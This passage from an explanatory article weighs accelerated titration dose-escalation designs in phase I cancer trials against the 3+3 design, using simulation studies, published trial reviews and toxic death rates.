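A side effect can serve as a warning only if it appears before the next dose increase. In *Towards new methods for the determination of dose limiting toxicities*, Postel-Vinay, Collette and colleagues (2014) collected results from 54 phase I trials of drugs aimed at specific molecules, with 2,084 patients. They counted 936 side effects of grade 3 or worse in the first course and 1,087 in later courses, up to the sixth. Almost a fifth of patients had their first such effect after the first course, too late for designs 2 and 3 to count it towards the switch.

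Drugs that act through the immune system can take even longer to cause side effects. *Design considerations for early-phase clinical trials of immune-oncology agents* cites an analysis of 576 people with melanoma who took nivolumab. Among those with side effects, half of the skin problems began within five weeks, but half of the kidney problems took more than 15 weeks to appear. In an accelerated trial with four-week courses and double steps, the fourth patient would start in week 12 on about 7.5 times the first patient's dose. If the first patient's kidneys failed in week 15, design 4 would count the event and end the accelerated phase, but three more people would already have started on higher doses.

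Cumulative toxicity also narrows the margin. In one trial of pyrazine diazohydroxide, α was 0.56, so more than half of each earlier dose still counted toward toxicity. A patient who stayed at the same dose for three courses would, by the third, be affected as much as a new patient given 2.1 times that dose, which is equivalent to a double step. If her dose had doubled each time, the third dose would affect her about as much as a dose 40% higher would affect a new patient.

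Cumulative toxicity seems to be uncommon. Only three of the 20 trials showed a substantial amount. Two of them tested pyrazine diazohydroxide, and slow bone marrow recovery forced investigators to lengthen the interval between courses. The third tested weekly flavone acetic acid, but four other trials of that drug showed none. Dancey and colleagues quote a 1996 workshop's conclusion that cumulative toxicity was too rare to justify banning intrapatient escalation.

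The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks, because few patients in these trials took the drug for long at rising doses. Only 9.5% of patients in the 20 trials had their own dose raised. *Phase I clinical and pharmacological study of chloroquinoxaline sulfonamide* reports no cumulative toxicity in 88 patients, but they received only 182 courses, or about two each. Even in the simulated trial, where nearly everyone completed three courses and the true α was zero, the 90% confidence interval for α extended to 0.67, which is higher than the estimate for any of the real trials.

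Some newer designs make the assumption about timing explicit. In the first stage of *TWICEBEE* (2026), all patients start at the same dose and move up one level per course until someone has a DLT. The second stage relies on a particular pattern of toxicity across courses, and the paper warns against using the method for drugs whose toxicity stays constant or grows over time. Investigators therefore need to know the pattern beforehand, which is difficult with a drug no human has taken.

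### How far the switch rule and smaller steps compensate

The switch rule is meant to stop the double steps before they pass the MTD. The same formula gives the chance that the rule fails for the two drugs above. The calculation assumes that design 3 raises the dose from one new patient to the next, with no information from returning patients. The true MTD is 16 steps above the starting dose for chloroquinoxaline sulfonamide and six for 9-aminocamptothecin.

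With chloroquinoxaline sulfonamide, about 30% of trials would take a double step beyond the MTD, and the first patient above it would have a 16% chance of grade 4 toxicity. With 9-aminocamptothecin, 87% of trials would overshoot the MTD, because only a DLT in the single patient at six steps would prevent it. A moderate side effect in that patient would nearly always be the trial's first, since the lower doses almost never cause one, and it takes two to stop the doubling. The next patient would have an 82% chance of grade 4 toxicity.

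Switching at the first moderate effect, as investigators did in the rogocekib trial, would reduce the share of trials that overshoot from 30% to 6% for chloroquinoxaline sulfonamide, but only from 87% to 69% for 9-aminocamptothecin. A stricter rule helps much more when a drug's side effects give plenty of warning than when they give hardly any. Its drawback is that more trials switch early. With chloroquinoxaline sulfonamide, about 17% of trials would switch at a seventh of the MTD or less, compared with about 1% under the second-event rule.

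Letting patients return for higher doses helps somewhat. Under design 4 with intrapatient escalation, three people would take the six-step dose of 9-aminocamptothecin at the same time if everyone stayed in the trial, and the chance of going higher would fall from 87% to 59%. But if the trial did go higher, two or three people would move up together, so the mistake would harm more people. The extra check after the first grade 2 effect would not prevent this, because the other two patients at that dose would already satisfy the requirement.

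Smaller steps after the switch protect later patients, but not the one whose side effect triggered it. For some drugs, even these steps are too large. With 9-aminocamptothecin, a single 40% increase from step six to step seven would raise each patient's chance of grade 4 (life-threatening) toxicity from 5% to 37%. If three patients received the new dose, there would be a 74% chance that at least one had such a reaction. A 20% increase would keep each patient's risk to 18%.

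Another approach is to make the next dose increase smaller as soon as one patient has a moderate (grade 2) side effect. Tighiouart and Rogatko (2024), in *Dose Finding in Oncology Trials Guided by Ordinal Toxicity Grades*, designed such a trial for the drug DZ-002. The first patient receives 0.8 mg per kilogram. If she has at most mild side effects, the next patient receives 1.6 mg per kilogram, a 100% increase. If she has a grade 2 effect, which may be a false alarm, the next patient receives 1.2 mg per kilogram, a 50% increase.

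Tighiouart and Rogatko tested the design on simulated drugs that differed in how often they gave an early warning, in the form of moderate or worse toxicity at the starting dose. When the true MTD was high, at 12.4 mg, raising the chance of this toxicity from 30% to 80% reduced the share of patients who received an overdose from 23% to 17%. When the MTD was 1.6 mg, the same change lowered the average DLT rate by only two percentage points. These conditions favoured the design, since the simulated patients' responses followed the same mathematical model used to choose their doses.

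## What do simulations show about the gains and the added toxicity?

To compare whole trials rather than one dose of one drug at a time, Simon and colleagues fitted their severity model to 20 completed trials of nine drugs, then used the estimates from each trial to simulate 1,000 new trials of each design. The standard design (1A in their notation) did not allow intrapatient escalation, while the accelerated designs (2B, 3B and 4B) did. Each simulated patient stayed for three courses, and the table groups patients by their worst side effect across all three. The remaining patients had a worst effect of grade 2.

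| Average per trial | Design 1 | Design 2 | Design 3 | Design 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 39.9 | 24.4 | 20.7 | 21.2 |
| Grade 0-1 at worst | 23.3 | 7.9 | 3.9 | 4.8 |
| Grade 3 at worst | 5.5 | 6.2 | 6.8 | 6.2 |
| Grade 4 at worst | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 3.2 |
| Share with grade 3-4 | 18% | 38% | 53% | 45% |
| Share with grade 4 | 5% | 12% | 20% | 15% |

The accelerated designs need roughly half as many patients as the standard design, and nearly all of the reduction is in patients who would have started at low doses. The reduction is largest when the starting dose is far too low. For six of the 20 sets of estimates, the standard design needed more than 55 patients on average.

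The four designs were about equally good at finding the MTD. They treated similar numbers of patients near it, because the accelerated designs also follow the 3+3 rule once side effects appear.

### Fewer patients or less time

A trial with fewer patients can be faster, though it isn't always. Suppose side effects begin only at the eleventh dose level, 29 times the starting dose. If one volunteer becomes available each month, design 1 takes 33 months to fill the first 11 levels, design 2 takes 11 months, and designs 3 and 4 take six months.

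If volunteers are already waiting, three can start as quickly as one, so the trial's length depends on the number of cohorts. With three-week courses, designs 1 and 2 both need 33 weeks for 11 cohorts. Designs 3 and 4 need 18 weeks, because double steps cut the number of cohorts to six.

In Simon and colleagues' simulations, design 2 needed slightly more cohorts than design 1, because it sometimes overshot the MTD and the investigators then had to test lower doses. Only the designs with double steps saved a substantial number of cohorts.

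Designs 3 and 4 are almost equally fast, but design 3 is more harmful. On average, a trial using design 3 has about one fewer patient with at most mild toxicity than a trial using design 4, 0.6 more with grade 3 toxicity and 1.1 more with grade 4. This is because only design 4 counts toxicity from later courses towards the switch. Simon and colleagues saw no real advantage in design 3 and considered designs 2 and 4 suitable for testing in patients.

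Intrapatient escalation accounts for part of the added harm. Without it, the average number of patients with grade 4 toxicity falls to 2.2 for design 2, 3.2 for design 3 and 2.8 for design 4, while the total number of patients hardly changes. Design 2 without intrapatient escalation has 7.4 patients per trial with grade 3 or 4 toxicity, the same as the standard design, though slightly more of them reach grade 4. It has 10.3 patients with at most mild toxicity, compared with 23.3 in the standard design.

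Single-patient cohorts therefore provide most of the benefit on their own. Adding intrapatient escalation to the standard design lowers the number of patients with at most mild toxicity only from 23.3 to 19.3.

### Counting patients or comparing shares

Dancey and colleagues described the added toxicity as "very small increases" in the average number of patients affected. Design 4 has about two more patients per trial with grade 3 or 4 toxicity and about 18 fewer with at most mild effects. But the number with grade 4 toxicity rises by two thirds under design 4, from 1.9 to 3.2, and more than doubles under design 3. The share of patients with grade 4 toxicity triples under design 4 and quadruples under design 3.

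The share of patients with grade 3 or 4 toxicity rises faster than the number because the trials are smaller. If design 4 had harmed no additional patients, 7.4 of its 21.2 patients, or about 35%, would still have had toxicity of that grade. Nearly two thirds of the increase from 18% to 45% therefore comes from treating fewer patients at low doses, and the rest comes from harming more patients.

That distinction doesn't matter to a patient deciding whether to enrol. Her risk of severe toxicity over three courses averages 45% in the accelerated trial and 18% in the other, and a consent form that mentioned only the two extra cases per trial would mislead her. She may still prefer the accelerated trial, because she is much less likely to spend it on a dose too low to work.

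A sponsor or ethics committee considering a single drug has more reason to look at the count of people harmed, because the drug needs one first-in-human trial. Acceleration adds about two cases of severe toxicity to that trial and requires 19 fewer volunteers.

For a hospital that runs one trial after another, the share matters again, because volunteers not needed for one drug can enrol in a trial of the next. With 400 volunteers, it could complete ten trials under design 1 or almost 19 under design 4. The number of people with grade 4 toxicity would rise from about 19 to 60, and the number with at most mild toxicity would fall from about 233 to 91. This increase in serious harm is much larger than the averages for a single trial suggest, because the hospital would also be running nearly twice as many trials.

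All of these comparisons count a patient with at most mild side effects as undertreated. This is a reasonable approximation for classical chemotherapy, where benefit and toxicity tend to rise together, but it is less reliable for drugs aimed at specific molecules, which may reach their full effect at a dose that causes few side effects. If the drug were of this kind, many of the 23 patients whom Simon and colleagues counted as undertreated might have had an adequate dose.

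### The drugs behind the averages

Acceleration added much more toxicity for some drugs than for others. In 12 of the 20 sets of estimates, designs 2 and 4 raised the expected number of patients with grade 4 toxicity by no more than one. They raised it by more than three in the three sets mentioned earlier, where toxicity rose very steeply with dose. Those three sets came from trials of 9-aminocamptothecin, cyclopentenylcytosine and a five-day schedule of pyrazine diazohydroxide, and they account for more than a third of the grade 4 toxicity that design 4 added across the 20 sets. Design 3 added even more toxicity than designs 2 and 4.

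The standard design was dangerous mostly with other drugs or schedules. Under this design (design 1), six sets of estimates produced at least three patients with grade 4 toxicity per trial, and only one of the six, from the cyclopentenylcytosine trial, is also among the three above. Three of the six involved substantial cumulative toxicity. The other three combined a narrow gap between dose-limiting and life-threatening toxicity with large variation from course to course. Accelerated designs may therefore add little harm with a drug that already harms many people under the standard rules, but much more with a drug that seems manageable when dose steps are small.

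The average increase of 1.3 patients under design 4 is a fair forecast only if the new drug is like a drug picked at random from these 20 trials. If animal tests suggest that toxicity rises steeply with dose, the three worst cases are a better guide.

### Weaknesses of the 1997 method

Simon and colleagues tested their designs on data simulated from a model that suits those designs. In the model, severity rises smoothly on a single scale, which favours a rule that uses moderate effects as a warning of severe ones. The model leaves out, for example, patients with a rare inability to clear the drug. Apart from cumulative toxicity, each effect appears in the course that caused it, so investigators never face an unexpected late reaction.

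The estimates of life-threatening (grade 4) toxicity have a more specific problem: in seven of the 20 trials, nobody had grade 4 toxicity, so there were no data for estimating its threshold, K3. The fitting procedure set K3 very high by default. In six of these trials, it was 15 to 35 dose steps above the DLT threshold, and 15 steps is a 155-fold increase in dose. Simon and colleagues acknowledged that these values were not meaningful but still used them, so in the simulations these drugs could hardly ever cause grade 4 toxicity, however fast the dose rose.

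A small trial with no grade 4 toxicity is weak evidence that the drug cannot cause it. If none of 30 patients has it, the true rate could still be almost 10% at the usual confidence level. If the seven sets contributed no cases, the other 13 would average 2.9 patients with grade 4 toxicity per trial under design 1, 4.6 under design 2, 6.6 under design 3 and 4.9 under design 4. The increase from design 1 to design 4 would then be two patients per trial instead of 1.3. The simulations also group deaths with life-threatening effects, so they don't estimate deaths separately.

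The assumption that every patient stays for three courses is also unrealistic. When patients leave early, fewer receive repeated dose increases, but design 4 loses some of its advantage over design 3.

The comparison between designs is more reliable than the absolute numbers, because every design was tested on the same simulated drugs and the 20 sets of estimates covered a wide range of conditions. The large reduction in patients treated at low doses follows almost directly from the designs' rules and would appear under nearly any model, but the amount of added toxicity depends much more on the assumptions.

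### A comparison of eleven designs

Le Tourneau, Gan and colleagues wrote in *Efficiency of New Dose Escalation Designs in Dose-Finding Phase I Trials* (2012) that simulations had consistently shown accelerated titration and model-based designs outperforming the 3+3 design. Later results were less favourable to accelerated titration. In *Systematic comparison of the statistical operating characteristics of various Phase I oncology designs* (2016), Ananthakrishnan, Green and colleagues compared eleven methods on three imaginary drugs, simulating 10,000 trials of each rule-based design for each drug. The true MTD was always the third dose level, where 20% of patients would have a DLT. At the fourth level, the rate was 71% for the drug with the steepest rise in toxicity and 34% for the drug with the most gradual.

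The table compares three of the methods. The first figure in each cell is for the steep drug and the second for the gradual one. The continual reassessment method had a preset sample size.

| | 3+3 | Simple accelerated titration | Continual reassessment method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients (median or preset) | 12 / 15 | 6 / 8 | 21 / 21 |
| Trials that chose the true MTD | 68% / 37% | 63% / 27% | 76% / 54% |
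| Patients dosed above the MTD | 18% / 24% | 43% / 49% | 9% / 16% |

Accelerated titration again needed the fewest patients, but it gave nearly half of them too high a dose. As in the 1997 study, the designs differ less in the number of patients overdosed than in the percentage. For the steep drug, about 3.1 patients per trial received an overdose under accelerated titration and about 2.4 under the 3+3 rule.

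The counts are close because a 3+3 trial usually has to dose above the MTD to find it. Applying both rules to the steep drug's DLT rates gives a 3+3 trial a 70% chance of reaching the fourth level, compared with about 85% for accelerated titration. The main difference is that the 3+3 trial treats many more people before it gets to that level.

The more serious problem was that accelerated titration more often selected a final dose above the MTD. It did so in 22% of trials of the steep drug, compared with 2% under the 3+3 rule, and in 56% of trials of the gradual drug, compared with 28%. Selecting too high a dose would also expose patients in the next stage of testing to excessive toxicity.

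Ananthakrishnan and colleagues tested a simpler design than any of the originals. It treated one patient at each dose level until someone had a dose-limiting toxicity (DLT), regardless of moderate side effects. When a dose proved too toxic, the level below became the maximum tolerated dose without further testing, even if only one patient had taken it. For the steep drug, 76% of trials would reach the fourth level without a DLT, and a single patient has a 29% chance of tolerating that level, so about 22% of trials would pass it after testing one patient. Accepting a dose that only one patient has taken therefore explains almost all of the overdosed recommendations.

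The original designs would catch most of these errors, because they require six patients at a dose before it can become the MTD. With a DLT rate of 71%, the chance that at most one of the five additional patients has a DLT is about 3%.

The main comparison also started just two dose levels below the MTD, which left little to gain from escalating quickly. When Ananthakrishnan and colleagues instead started the steep drug at about 1/27 of its MTD, the median trial size was nine patients under accelerated titration and 21 under the 3+3 rule. Accelerated titration treated 53% of patients below the MTD, compared with 71% under the 3+3 rule, and the accuracy of both methods barely changed.

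### The FDA's intervention in 2012

In June 2012, the FDA reviewed a plan for a first trial of OVI-117, a drug for advanced solid tumours. The investigators proposed choosing doses by Escalation with Overdose Control (EWOC), a model-based method with the kind of overdose limit described earlier. They planned to treat 30 patients and could choose any dose from 130 to 3,500 mg per square metre.

The FDA asked the investigators to specify the dose levels in advance and treat one patient at each level only until the first grade 2 effect that the drug might have caused. From then on, every level needed at least three patients. No dose increase could exceed 100%, or 50% after the first grade 2 effect. If a third or more of the patients at a dose had DLTs, the investigators were not to go higher "even if the model recommends it".

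In *FDA and Innovative Designs*, Rogatko, Cook-Wiens and colleagues describe this as the agency rejecting EWOC and imposing accelerated titration. The last condition seems to leave room for a model, but they report that they had to use accelerated titration. Rogatko helped to invent EWOC, and they call the case a "missed opportunity" in the paper's subtitle. The paper gives the applicants' side and does not explain the agency's reasons.

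The dispute led the group to compare the two methods in *Escalation with Overdose Control is More Efficient and Safer than Accelerated Titration* (2015). They simulated nine combinations of MTD and moderate toxicity, with 1,000 trials of each design per combination. EWOC's target was a dose that causes DLTs in 33% of patients. EWOC came closer to the true MTD in most comparisons, and it always gave more patients a dose within 15% of the MTD. It kept this advantage when the simulated drugs did not follow the model it uses to choose doses.

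The evidence that EWOC is safer is much weaker. The average DLT rate was 22.8% under accelerated titration, while EWOC usually came slightly below its 33% target. Accelerated titration was clearly worse only when the starting dose was already the MTD, and nearly half of patients then had a DLT. In those simulations, the first patient was always assumed to tolerate the dose, so the second always received an overdose. Starting at the MTD should be rare because starting doses are usually cautious.

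Other choices in the simulations also favoured EWOC. The 3+3 stage of accelerated titration tends to choose a dose with a DLT rate nearer 20% than 33%, so some of its measured error is a difference in caution. The simulated drugs also caused moderate or worse toxicity in 20%, 50% or 80% of patients even at the lowest dose, although investigators choose accelerated titration mainly because they expect very little toxicity at the early doses. Since the FDA's version switches to the 3+3 stage at the first grade 2 effect, many of these trials would have slowed almost immediately. A trial that started at 0.01 on the simulation's dose scale and switched at the second patient would need about nine more steps of 50% to reach an MTD of 0.7, with at least three patients at each step. This helps explain why some of the accelerated trials needed more than 50 patients.

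Neither this study nor the comparison of eleven designs tested the original rule from Simon and colleagues, which was to switch at the second grade 2 effect. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues ignored grade 2 effects, and the EWOC group switched at the first one. The later results therefore show what happens under a looser rule and a stricter one, but they don't confirm or refute the toxicity figures from 1997.

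### Newer combinations

Statisticians have since tried to keep the fast start and replace the 3+3 stage. In *Introduction of accelerated BOIN design and facilitation of its application*, Kojima, Wende and Zhao (2023) used single patients at the two lowest doses, applied the BOIN rules throughout, and ended the trial once six patients had taken the current dose and the rules called for staying there. With a target DLT rate of 30%, this design found the correct MTD about 18 percentage points more often than the 3+3 rule. It needed almost the same number of patients and took three months longer on average.

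The accelerated version of BOIN needed about nine fewer patients and 14 fewer months than ordinary BOIN, and was only 2.4 percentage points less accurate. Single-patient cohorts at two doses can reduce the number of patients by at most four, so much of the reduction must come from the stopping rule. Kojima and colleagues did not report how many simulated patients had DLTs or received overdoses, which leaves the effect on safety unknown.

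Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2023) studied intrapatient escalation in *AIDE*. Their design lets a patient move to a higher dose only if both her own results and those of other patients suggest that the dose is reasonably safe. In simulations, it needed substantially fewer patients to find the MTD than designs that keep each patient at one dose.

*Comparing intrapatient dose escalation to other dose-finding designs* (2021) found that intrapatient escalation followed by the 3+3 rule was more accurate than the alternatives and needed fewer patients when the true MTD was the highest dose in the trial. When the MTD was lower, the design gave more doses above it and more often recommended too high a dose. Using the continual reassessment method for the second stage improved the results because it lowered the dose faster after an overshoot.

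## What happened in the trials that used single-patient cohorts and large early steps?

Nobody has randomised drugs between an accelerated design and the standard one, so the evidence from real patients comes from reviews of published trials. In those trials, investigators rarely went above the recommended dose while still taking large steps. But the reviews did not find the savings in patients and time that the simulations predicted.

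### The first 36 accelerated trials

In 2005, Dancey and colleagues found their 36 accelerated trials by searching for articles that cited Simon and colleagues' original paper. They checked whether any patient had taken more than the recommended phase 2 dose (RP2D) and whether anyone had died of obvious or suspected toxicity. They attributed an overdose or death to the accelerated phase if the rules of that phase had set the patient's dose.

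| | Accelerated phase | Whole trial |
|---|---|---|
| Patients per trial, median (range) | 5 (0-15) | 22 (7-74) |
| Dose levels, median (range) | 3 (0-12) | 6 (3-15) |
| Patients above the RP2D, median (range) | 0 (0-6) | 6 (0-28) |
| Deaths from toxicity, all 36 trials | 1 | 13 |

Four of the 36 trials (11%, 95% confidence interval 3% to 26%) exceeded the recommended phase 2 dose during the accelerated phase, none by more than one dose level. This rate is within the range calculated earlier for chloroquinoxaline sulfonamide and far below the range for 9-aminocamptothecin, as one would expect if investigators avoided using accelerated designs for drugs whose severe toxicity appears with little warning.

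Dancey and colleagues wrote that only one patient died in the accelerated phase "among the 911 patients enrolled in these studies". Most of the 911 enrolled after that phase had ended, so the comparison makes it sound safer than the data can show. If five patients per trial is typical, about 180 people took part in the accelerated phase. One death among 180 is 0.6%, and the true rate could be as high as 3%.

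Dancey and colleagues' table lists 13 deaths from toxicity (1.4% of patients) over the full course of the trials. At least half the trials had none, and at least one had three.

Dancey and colleagues warned that acceleration may also have contributed to some of the later deaths. A trial that has doubled the dose at each step reaches the switch to standard rules with very little experience of the lower doses. If the last doubling has already passed the eventual RP2D, the switch rule adds two more patients at that dose. If the group has few enough DLTs in its first course, three more patients start one level higher. All of them may be overdosed because of a step taken in the accelerated phase, even though the trial is now following the standard rules.

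### Is a death rate of 1.4% high?

The usual benchmark for deaths from toxicity in phase I cancer trials is about 0.5%. *Risks and benefits of phase 1 oncology trials, 1991 through 2002* (Horstmann, McCabe and colleagues, 2005) reviewed all the adult phase I cancer trials sponsored by one programme of the US National Cancer Institute. The review covered 460 trials with 11,935 participants, according to HealthDay's *Phase I Cancer Trials More Effective Than Thought*, and toxicity killed 0.49% of the participants. At that rate, four or five of 911 patients would have died, and 13 or more deaths would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times.

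However, Horstmann and colleagues included trials of vaccines, drug combinations and drugs already on the market. The accelerated trials each tested a single drug, often a relative of established cytotoxic (cell-killing) chemotherapies such as doxorubicin and the taxanes.

A 2004 review by Roberts and colleagues is a closer comparison. It covered 213 trials of single experimental drugs, with 6,474 patients, according to an official summary titled *Early Phase Clinical Trials Are Significantly Safer*. The toxic death rate was 0.54%, but the odds of dying were about four times as high with a cytotoxic drug as with a targeted one.

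*The Effects of Novel Design Strategies on the Risks and Benefits*, a 2006 Yale medical thesis by Koyfman, examined cytotoxic drugs separately. In 149 trials of single cytotoxic drugs published from 2002 to 2004, about 1% of patients died of toxicity. At that rate, nine deaths would be expected among 911 patients, and chance would produce 13 or more about one time in eight.

| Review | Trials | Patients | Toxic deaths |
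|---|---|---|---|
| Dancey and colleagues | 36 accelerated trials, published by 2005 | 911 | 1.4% |
| Horstmann and colleagues | 460 trials of all kinds, 1991-2002 | 11,935 | 0.49% |
| Roberts and colleagues | 213 trials of single experimental drugs, 1991-2002 | 6,474 | 0.54% |
| Koyfman | 221 trials of all kinds, published in 2002 | 6,008 | 1.1% |
| Koyfman | 149 trials of single cytotoxic drugs, 2002-2004 | 4,350 | 1% |
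| Chihara and colleagues | 465 trials for solid tumours, 2000-2019 | 13,847 | 0.7% |

The reviews differ partly in what they count. Koyfman included any death that a trial's report did not expressly call unrelated to treatment, which probably raised his figures. Roberts and colleagues found that the rate of treatment-related death fell from 1.1% in the early 1990s to 0.06% around 2000. In Chihara and colleagues' later data, the risk stayed steady at under 1% for two decades, according to the National Cancer Institute's *phase 1 cancer clinical trials benefit participants*. The rate also depends on who takes part. *Risk and surrogate benefit for pediatric Phase I trials in oncology* (2018) found that about one participant in 50 in children's phase I cancer trials dies of drug-related effects.

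The 95% confidence interval for the death rate in the accelerated trials runs from 0.8% to 2.4%, so they may have been no deadlier than other trials of cytotoxic drugs, or more than twice as deadly. Detecting a doubling from 0.7% to 1.4% would normally take about 3,300 patients in each group. Enrolling that many in the accelerated group would take more than 130 trials of average size.

Dancey and colleagues were more confident, concluding that accelerated designs might offer patients more benefit "with little increase in risk". They cited the 0.5% benchmark and an editorial arguing that such a low rate suggests excessive caution when the disease often kills quickly. They did not compare the benchmark with the 1.4% rate in their own trials.

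### The savings that reviewers found

Dancey and colleagues had no standard trials for comparison. *"Classical 3 + 3 design" versus "accelerated titration designs"* (Penel, Isambert and colleagues, 2009) compared the two designs in 270 phase I cancer trials published from 1997 to 2008. Only about 27 of them (10%) used an accelerated design. These trials explored seven dose levels, compared with five in the standard trials, and treated 46% of patients below the RP2D, compared with 56%. Both differences were statistically significant.

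But the accelerated trials did not enrol fewer patients, finish enrolment sooner, or prove more effective. The ten-point reduction in undertreatment is also modest. In Simon and colleagues' simulations, the share of patients with at most mild side effects, a related but different measure, fell further, from 58% under the standard design to 23% under design 4. Penel and colleagues still considered the accelerated design an effective alternative to 3+3.

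A 2012 review by Le Tourneau and colleagues covered a narrower group of 84 first-in-human trials of targeted drugs, published between January 2000 and April 2010. Each trial tested one drug and reached an MTD. Accelerated titration was much more common in this group, with 42% of the trials using it. The table gives averages per trial, except for dose levels, which are medians.

| | 3+3 (41 trials) | Accelerated (35 trials) | Modified continual reassessment (6 trials) |
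|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 44 | 41 | 38 |
| Patients below the MTD | 20 | 19 | 23 |
| Patients above the MTD | 9 | 10 | 4 |
| MTD as a multiple of the starting dose | 9 | 22 | 30 |
| Dose levels | 6 | 8 | 10 |

The accelerated trials were barely smaller than the standard ones and treated almost as many patients below the MTD. They also weren't faster, with a median duration of 28 months compared with 26 for standard trials, although only ten accelerated and eight standard trials reported duration.

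Le Tourneau and colleagues gave no figures for severe toxicity, so the best available guide to safety is the number of patients treated above the MTD. The numbers were close, at nine and ten, which suggests that acceleration added little overdosing in these trials. This partly eases the concern raised by Dancey and colleagues.

Both figures are higher than the 3+3 rule would suggest, since it allows at most six patients at a dose before investigators must decide whether it is too high. In a few trials, investigators lowered the MTD retrospectively because of toxicity that appeared after the official observation period, so people who had started at what seemed an acceptable dose then counted as overdosed.

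### Why real trials saved less than simulated ones

In Le Tourneau and colleagues' figures, accelerated and standard trials differed most in their starting doses. The average MTD was 22 times the starting dose in accelerated trials and nine times in standard ones. With modified Fibonacci steps, a trial reaches nine times the starting dose at about the sixth level and 22 times at about the ninth. A standard trial that started as far below the MTD as the accelerated ones would have needed three more levels, with at least nine more patients treated below the MTD. The accelerated trials seem to have avoided most of those extra patients. This estimate is rough, because the ratios ranged from 1 to 216 and a few extreme trials could have raised the average.

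Investigators may have chosen lower starting doses because they planned to accelerate. Dancey and colleagues thought so, and complained that the lower starts made the designs less effective. If they were right, patients got a more cautious first dose instead of a smaller trial. Another explanation, from Le Tourneau and colleagues, is that investigators both expect a long dose escalation and choose a faster design when animal tests show a wide gap between useful and harmful doses.

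The extra distance also explains why trials took as long as before. Double steps save time only if they reduce the number of dose levels, and in both reviews the accelerated trials went through two more levels than the standard ones.

Investigators also lost some of the design's efficiency by changing its rules. Of the 36 trials that Dancey and colleagues reviewed, 19 changed the size of the dose steps after the accelerated phase, mostly to smaller ones, though a few used steps of 50% to 67%. Eight trials changed the rule for ending the accelerated phase, three changed the early dose steps, and two changed the number of patients per dose.

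Smaller late steps require more patients because at least three start at each dose level. Suppose a trial switches to these steps at a quarter of the dose it eventually recommends. The remaining fourfold increase takes about four steps of 40%, or 12 patients, but nearly eight steps of 20%, or about 24 patients. The 12 extra patients would cancel almost two thirds of the average reduction in patients that Simon and colleagues predicted.

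An early switch to standard cohorts limits how much the accelerated phase can reduce enrollment. In Dancey and colleagues' review, the typical accelerated phase covered three dose levels with five patients. A standard trial would have needed nine, so the smaller cohorts reduced enrollment by about four people, plus any who would have started on the skipped levels.

Standard trials also used fewer patients in practice than in the simulations. Simon and colleagues had predicted that a standard trial would need 40 patients and an accelerated one 21 to 24. The 36 accelerated trials averaged 25. The trials in Koyfman's cytotoxic sample, two thirds of which used modified Fibonacci or more cautious steps, averaged 30. One reason may be that modified Fibonacci steps are larger at the start than the 40% steps in the simulations.

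Many trials also add an expansion cohort, a further group of patients who take the chosen dose so that investigators can learn more about it. These cohorts can range from four patients to several hundred (Paoletti, Ezzalfani and Le Tourneau, 2015, *Statistical controversies in clinical research*). They increase the total number of patients whichever design found the dose, so it is hard to see from that total whether a design treated a few fewer patients at low doses.

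Sixteen of the 36 trials left out intrapatient escalation, and only 22% of the trials in Koyfman's cytotoxic sample allowed it. Leaving it out does little to explain the size of the trials, because intrapatient escalation hardly affected patient numbers in the simulations.

Dancey and colleagues wrote that many investigators expected intrapatient escalation to make little difference to a trial's efficiency and worried about its safety and the practical rules for using it. Dancey and colleagues themselves saw no sign that it had harmed patients in the accelerated trials. Roberts and colleagues found that the odds of a tumour response were 1.7 times as high in trials that allowed it, with no difference in toxicity. Koyfman found no difference in tumour response or toxicity.

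### Large steps and small cohorts

The accelerated designs combine large steps with small cohorts, and most reviews cannot show which of the two matters. Koyfman analysed the two separately in 149 trials of cytotoxic drugs. Koyfman, Agrawal and colleagues later published a journal version, *Risks and benefits associated with novel phase 1 oncology trial designs* (2007).

Koyfman called a trial's steps aggressive if at least the first two doubled the dose, which happened in about a third of the trials. Severe blood toxicity affected 17% of patients in those trials, compared with 10% in trials with modified Fibonacci steps. Other severe toxicity affected 17% and 13%, a difference that could be due to chance. The aggressive trials showed no benefit in tumour response, which occurred in 1% of patients, compared with 2% in the modified Fibonacci trials.

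Trials that put fewer than three patients on at least one dose level had about the same toxicity as the others. The simulations had also suggested that single-patient cohorts do less harm than double steps. But the simulations had predicted that small cohorts would greatly reduce the number of patients needed, and Koyfman found no reduction.

Koyfman's results for the most cautious trials show that such comparisons can mislead. In trials where the first step less than doubled the dose, 17% of patients had severe blood toxicity and 20% had other severe toxicity, both at least as high as in the aggressive trials. The small steps are unlikely to have caused this. Koyfman suggested that investigators chose them for drugs they already knew to be potent, including many already on the market. These trials also averaged 26 patients, compared with 34 in the aggressive ones, perhaps because investigators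 knew better where to start.

Dancey and colleagues found that investigators favoured accelerated designs for drugs from chemical classes that others had already studied, and for biological drugs that seemed unlikely to cause severe, irreversible organ damage. If an accelerated trial of a mild drug is about as toxic as a standard trial of a harsh one, the accelerated design may have added harm that the comparison hides.

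Investigators had probably reserved doubling for safer drugs, yet it was associated with more toxicity, which makes Koyfman's finding about aggressive steps harder to dismiss. Some of the difference in toxicity may still reflect the doses patients received. In the aggressive trials, 55% of patients received at least the RP2D, compared with 46% in the modified Fibonacci trials, although this gap in dosing could be due to chance.

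The best way to compare the designs is to test the same drug under both. Koyfman describes one such pair of trials, which investigators discussed at a 1998 workshop. Two institutions were testing the drug at the same time. One used a traditional design and needed 12 patients for three dose levels. The other used single-patient cohorts and intrapatient escalation until toxicity appeared, and made eight dose increases with 15 patients. The simulations predicted this kind of saving, but one pair of trials provides little evidence about rare harms.

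Investigators cannot produce more such pairs by replaying old trials. Paoletti and colleagues point out that if a trial treated 38 patients, nobody can know what would have happened under a design that needed 44. A proper experiment would have to assign whole trials to different designs, and Koyfman thought that prospective comparisons would be very difficult.

The reviews also leave out trials that might have changed the results. All the reviews relied on published reports, and Le Tourneau and colleagues excluded trials that never reached an MTD. In some of those excluded trials, acceleration may have moved quickly through doses that caused almost no toxicity.

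The reviews also cannot show which design finds the right dose more often. Le Tourneau and colleagues could not assess this because the true maximum tolerated dose (MTD) of a real drug is unknown. Later evidence suggests that phase I trials in general often get the dose wrong. According to Paoletti and colleagues, a quarter of the cancer drugs registered by the FDA have a different dose on their label from the one identified in phase I trials. Among patients treated with the lung cancer drug ceritinib at its MTD, 62% needed a lower dose after the third course.

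### How often investigators use the design now

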